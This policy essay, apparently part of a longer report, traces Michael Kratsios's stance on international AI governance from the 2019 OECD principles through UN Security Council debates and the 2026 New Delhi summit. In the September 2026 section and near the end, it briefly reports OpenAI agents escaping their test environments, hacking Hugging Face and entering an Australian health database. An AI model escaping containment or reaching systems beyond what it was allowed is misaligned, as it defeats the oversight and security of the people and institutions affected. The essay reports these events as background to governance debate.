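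Kratsios was stricter about admitting China to a working body. "The CCP and China will not be able to join this organization," he told Fox News, because they did not meet its standards on human rights and democratic values. China had supported both in writing a year earlier. Kratsios was now judging governments by their conduct, which makes more sense than judging them by what they sign, but it also amounts to conceding that China's support for the G20 principles had proved very little.

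Kratsios complained to the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying, at the United Nations, to "shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance". He did not name the companies or the forum, which was most likely the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards. This was a more concrete worry than the wording of a declaration, because even voluntary technical standards can influence what manufacturers build and what governments buy.

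GPAI was poorly suited to countering the surveillance standards that Chinese companies proposed at the UN. Kratsios had made sure that it would not set standards, so it could not produce rival ones. It could offer research, expert advice and a display of democratic unity, but anyone who wanted to stop a Chinese standard would still have to do so in the UN body considering it.

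## Rejecting global governance of AI at the UN

In September 2025 Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised "global governance" of AI. He uses the phrase to mean control by international bodies, while many diplomats use it for any coordination between governments on AI, which would include the OECD principles he endorsed in Paris.

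### The Security Council, September 2025

South Korea, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, convened a debate on AI and international security on 24 September 2025. A month earlier, the UN General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties, and a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing safe development, gaps in capacity between countries, AI's social and economic effects, and how national rules can work together.

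The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, opened the debate by asking for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", particularly for military uses of AI, and for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios and wanted the UN to play "a central role in global AI governance", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

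Kratsios replied that "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", but accounts differ on how he finished the sentence. The transcript and the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "in global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* has "and global governance of AI", which would mean he rejected all international governance of AI rather than only centralised control. Five months later he removed the ambiguity by leaving centralised control out of the sentence and rejecting global governance of AI as a whole.

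He offered American technology instead. An export programme would sell "full-stack" packages, which combine the layers of an AI system from chips to applications, so that allies could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American components. He called on the other Council members to pursue prosperity and security through "dealmaking and diplomacy" too.

Kratsios acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and reinforce "systems of political control and social engineering", and said the United States would hold its own national security systems to American standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency. But he said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" endangered progress. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had told the same meeting that nobody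 yet knew how to control the most advanced systems reliably. Kratsios thanked him for his briefing but did not answer that point.

The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised a "respectful but firm" refusal to let the UN dictate American policy, and a supportive article in the Washington Examiner called that week's General Assembly a "watershed moment for AI diplomacy". Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, thought Kratsios was wrong about the UN's role. In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Gill said the new bodies were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states.

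### New Delhi, February 2026

Kratsios led the US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. On 20 February 2026, he told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", a position he said the administration had "now said many times". He said that governance "must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

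He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue had by then held a launch meeting in New York but not yet a full session, so he had very little to judge it on. The first full session, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes, opened in Geneva in July.

The offer was much more detailed than the one he had made at the UN. Several US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help developing countries pay for American AI systems, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help install them. Another initiative would connect foreign companies with American suppliers, so that buying American did not mean giving up a domestic industry. Industry would also lead an initiative on technical standards for AI agents.

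This is a real answer to countries that fear being left behind, and financing is probably worth more to many of them than a UN declaration. It is also a sales pitch for American technology. A country that builds its "sovereign" AI on American chips and models controls its own data centre and can train models for its own language, but it still depends on its American suppliers for newer chips and models.

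Kratsios argued that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he thought the world had abandoned out of fear. Guterres draws almost the opposite lesson from the technology. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he groups nuclear energy with aviation and medicine as technologies that earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

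Kratsios came close to that view when he talked about the United States. He named a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on American adoption of AI, and said that regulatory and other policy frameworks were "necessary to earn the public's trust". He wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would protect children, intellectual property and workers, and prevent censorship. The other limit was regulatory uncertainty, which he thought regulators could best reduce by updating each sector's existing rules.

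The summit also produced a declaration. Common Dreams, quoting Kratsios's speech, reported beforehand that the United States "apparently" would not endorse it. According to Agence France-Presse, both the United States and China signed. The United States had refused to sign the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. The New Delhi text was voluntary and fairly general, so signing it committed the administration to little. Still, Kratsios had just told delegates that putting their own people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" efforts.

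### The Security Council, September 2026

France called a ministerial briefing on the most advanced AI systems for 23 September 2026, during its own presidency of the Security Council. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

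Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to cooperate. Altman wanted international standards, quick reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported. Amodei asked for common ways of testing models for misuse and loss of control.

Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue, there and elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause [AI's] further development" or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He again offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits, according to the Associated Press report *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026).

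The speech followed the president's position. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and Roytburg (2026) reported the harsher phrase quoted in the title *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Kratsios spoke for the US government on each of these occasions, as he had in 2019, so a change in what he said does not necessarily mean that his personal beliefs changed.

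This time the criticism came from close allies too. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology executives were warning that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and "they are right". He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the administration "lonely" in insisting that AI should accelerate without governments setting ground rules, and contrasted Trump even with Xi Jinping. Kratsios could be right despite being outnumbered, but opposition to international rules is harder to present as a defence of American companies when the heads of two leading ones are asking for international standards.

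### What differs from 2019

| | 2019 | 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum | The OECD, then the G20 | The UN Security Council and a global summit |
| Legal force | Endorsed a non-binding text | Rejected central control, and criticised a UN forum that cannot make rules |
| Regulation | Warned against "onerous and duplicative" rules | Warned against over-regulation; favoured sector rules and a national framework |
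| Rights | Freedom, privacy, dignity and civil liberties | Privacy, civil liberties and transparency, under US law |
| Safety | Warned against dwelling on "perceived harms" | Warned against "speculative risks" and "so-called existential risk" |
| Equity and the environment | Did not mention them | Called them ideological obsessions |
| China | Referred to "authoritarian governments" | Referred to "competitor nations" |

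Kratsios's attitude to regulation has changed least. If anything, he was more specific in New Delhi than in Paris about which rules he would accept.

Kratsios's tone changed most on equity and the environment. In Paris he did not mention what the first OECD principle says about them, but in New Delhi he listed "climate or equity" among the obsessions that he said become excuses for bureaucracy. He did not distinguish the goals themselves from how regulators use them, though he could argue that he objects only to the latter.

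Membership matters more at the UN than it did at the OECD. China has a Security Council veto and wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and in 2020 Kratsios insisted on keeping China out of GPAI. Yet China supported the G20 principles, and by September 2026 the US had a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The administration is evidently willing to deal with China on AI, but it seems to object to doing so in a body where China and many other governments help set the agenda.

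### The case that he has been consistent

In Paris, Kratsios defended each country's freedom to regulate in its own way. In 2020 he joined GPAI only after securing, by his account, a promise that it would not set standards or make policy. Nothing he said at the UN contradicts these positions, and he has never supported an international body with power over national AI policy.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Kratsios signed with two other officials, listed the OECD alongside the UN, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union as organisations that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. The administration supported "likeminded nations working together" but complained that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape surveillance standards. Kratsios had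 made the last complaint in nearly the same words to the Associated Press in 2020. The plan called for American diplomats to argue for a different approach inside these bodies and did not propose leaving them.

The administration has also kept cooperating with friendly governments. Kratsios addressed G7 ministers in December 2025. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. Later that month, Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The G20 text of September 2026 also suggests that the administration still accepts non-binding statements when the United States does much of the drafting.

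### The case that he has moved

It is hard to explain Kratsios's attack on the Global Dialogue as an objection to central control alone. The Dialogue has no more power over American law than GPAI did, and perhaps less influence than the OECD, which monitors what its adherents do. The administration also opposed the scientific panel, although the panel only reviews evidence. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing its 40 members. Kratsios had said in Paris that the OECD works best when it does research and brings together different perspectives, which is roughly what the two UN bodies are meant to do.

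Kratsios's best answer is that a forum can "drift" from discussion to making rules, as some of its supporters want. In November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the panel to build cooperation, including a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight". In the 2025 debate, Panama had called for an international regulatory framework, and Denmark, an OECD member and US ally, had called for a "cohesive global framework". Gill may be right about what the UN bodies can do today, but Kratsios has reason to worry that they might later make rules.

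But the OECD's work on AI also made its way into European law, as its privacy guidelines had before. Kratsios accepted that risk in 2019. The difference now is probably that Washington trusts the UN less than it trusts the OECD and has less control over the text there, and that the administration is more hostile to the UN in general.

The charge that Kratsios now cares less about trust is weak, since he told the New Delhi summit that public trust needed policy frameworks and named some of the protections he wanted. The charge is stronger on safety, mainly because he has kept the same conclusion despite new evidence. In 2019 he asked for policy based on "facts and clear evidence" rather than fear. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped, and the escape had crossed borders, at least in Australia's case. He could reasonably say that this calls for better American rules rather than global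 ones. But American rules alone don't settle how another country should protect itself from an American company's system, which was a large part of what the Council had met to discuss.

### Where the 2019 commitment stands

OECD governments revised the principles in May 2024, by which time there were 47 adherents, including the European Union. Besides the provision on safely overriding or retiring a system, they added language on misinformation, responsible business conduct and environmental sustainability. They also changed the heading of the recommendation on regulation to include an "interoperable governance and policy environment", meaning national rules that can work together. The United States agreed to this under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration inherited the commitment and does not appear to have withdrawn from it.

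The United States still adheres to a text recommending that governments cooperate on AI governance, though without a central authority. This is consistent with Kratsios's speeches if "governance" means compatible national rules, but it is harder to reconcile with his telling delegates that governance must be local.

Kratsios mentioned neither the OECD nor its principles in his 2025 UN speech or his New Delhi speech. The UN speech was short, so the omission there means little. But in New Delhi he talked at length about what was wrong with international forums, and the principles would have been his best example of governments agreeing on AI without bureaucracy or central control.

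The United States has shown little sign of renewed support at the G20 either. It boycotted the November 2025 summit, where leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles. The US-led text from the following September is closer to Vought's 2020 guidance than to what Kratsios endorsed in Paris.
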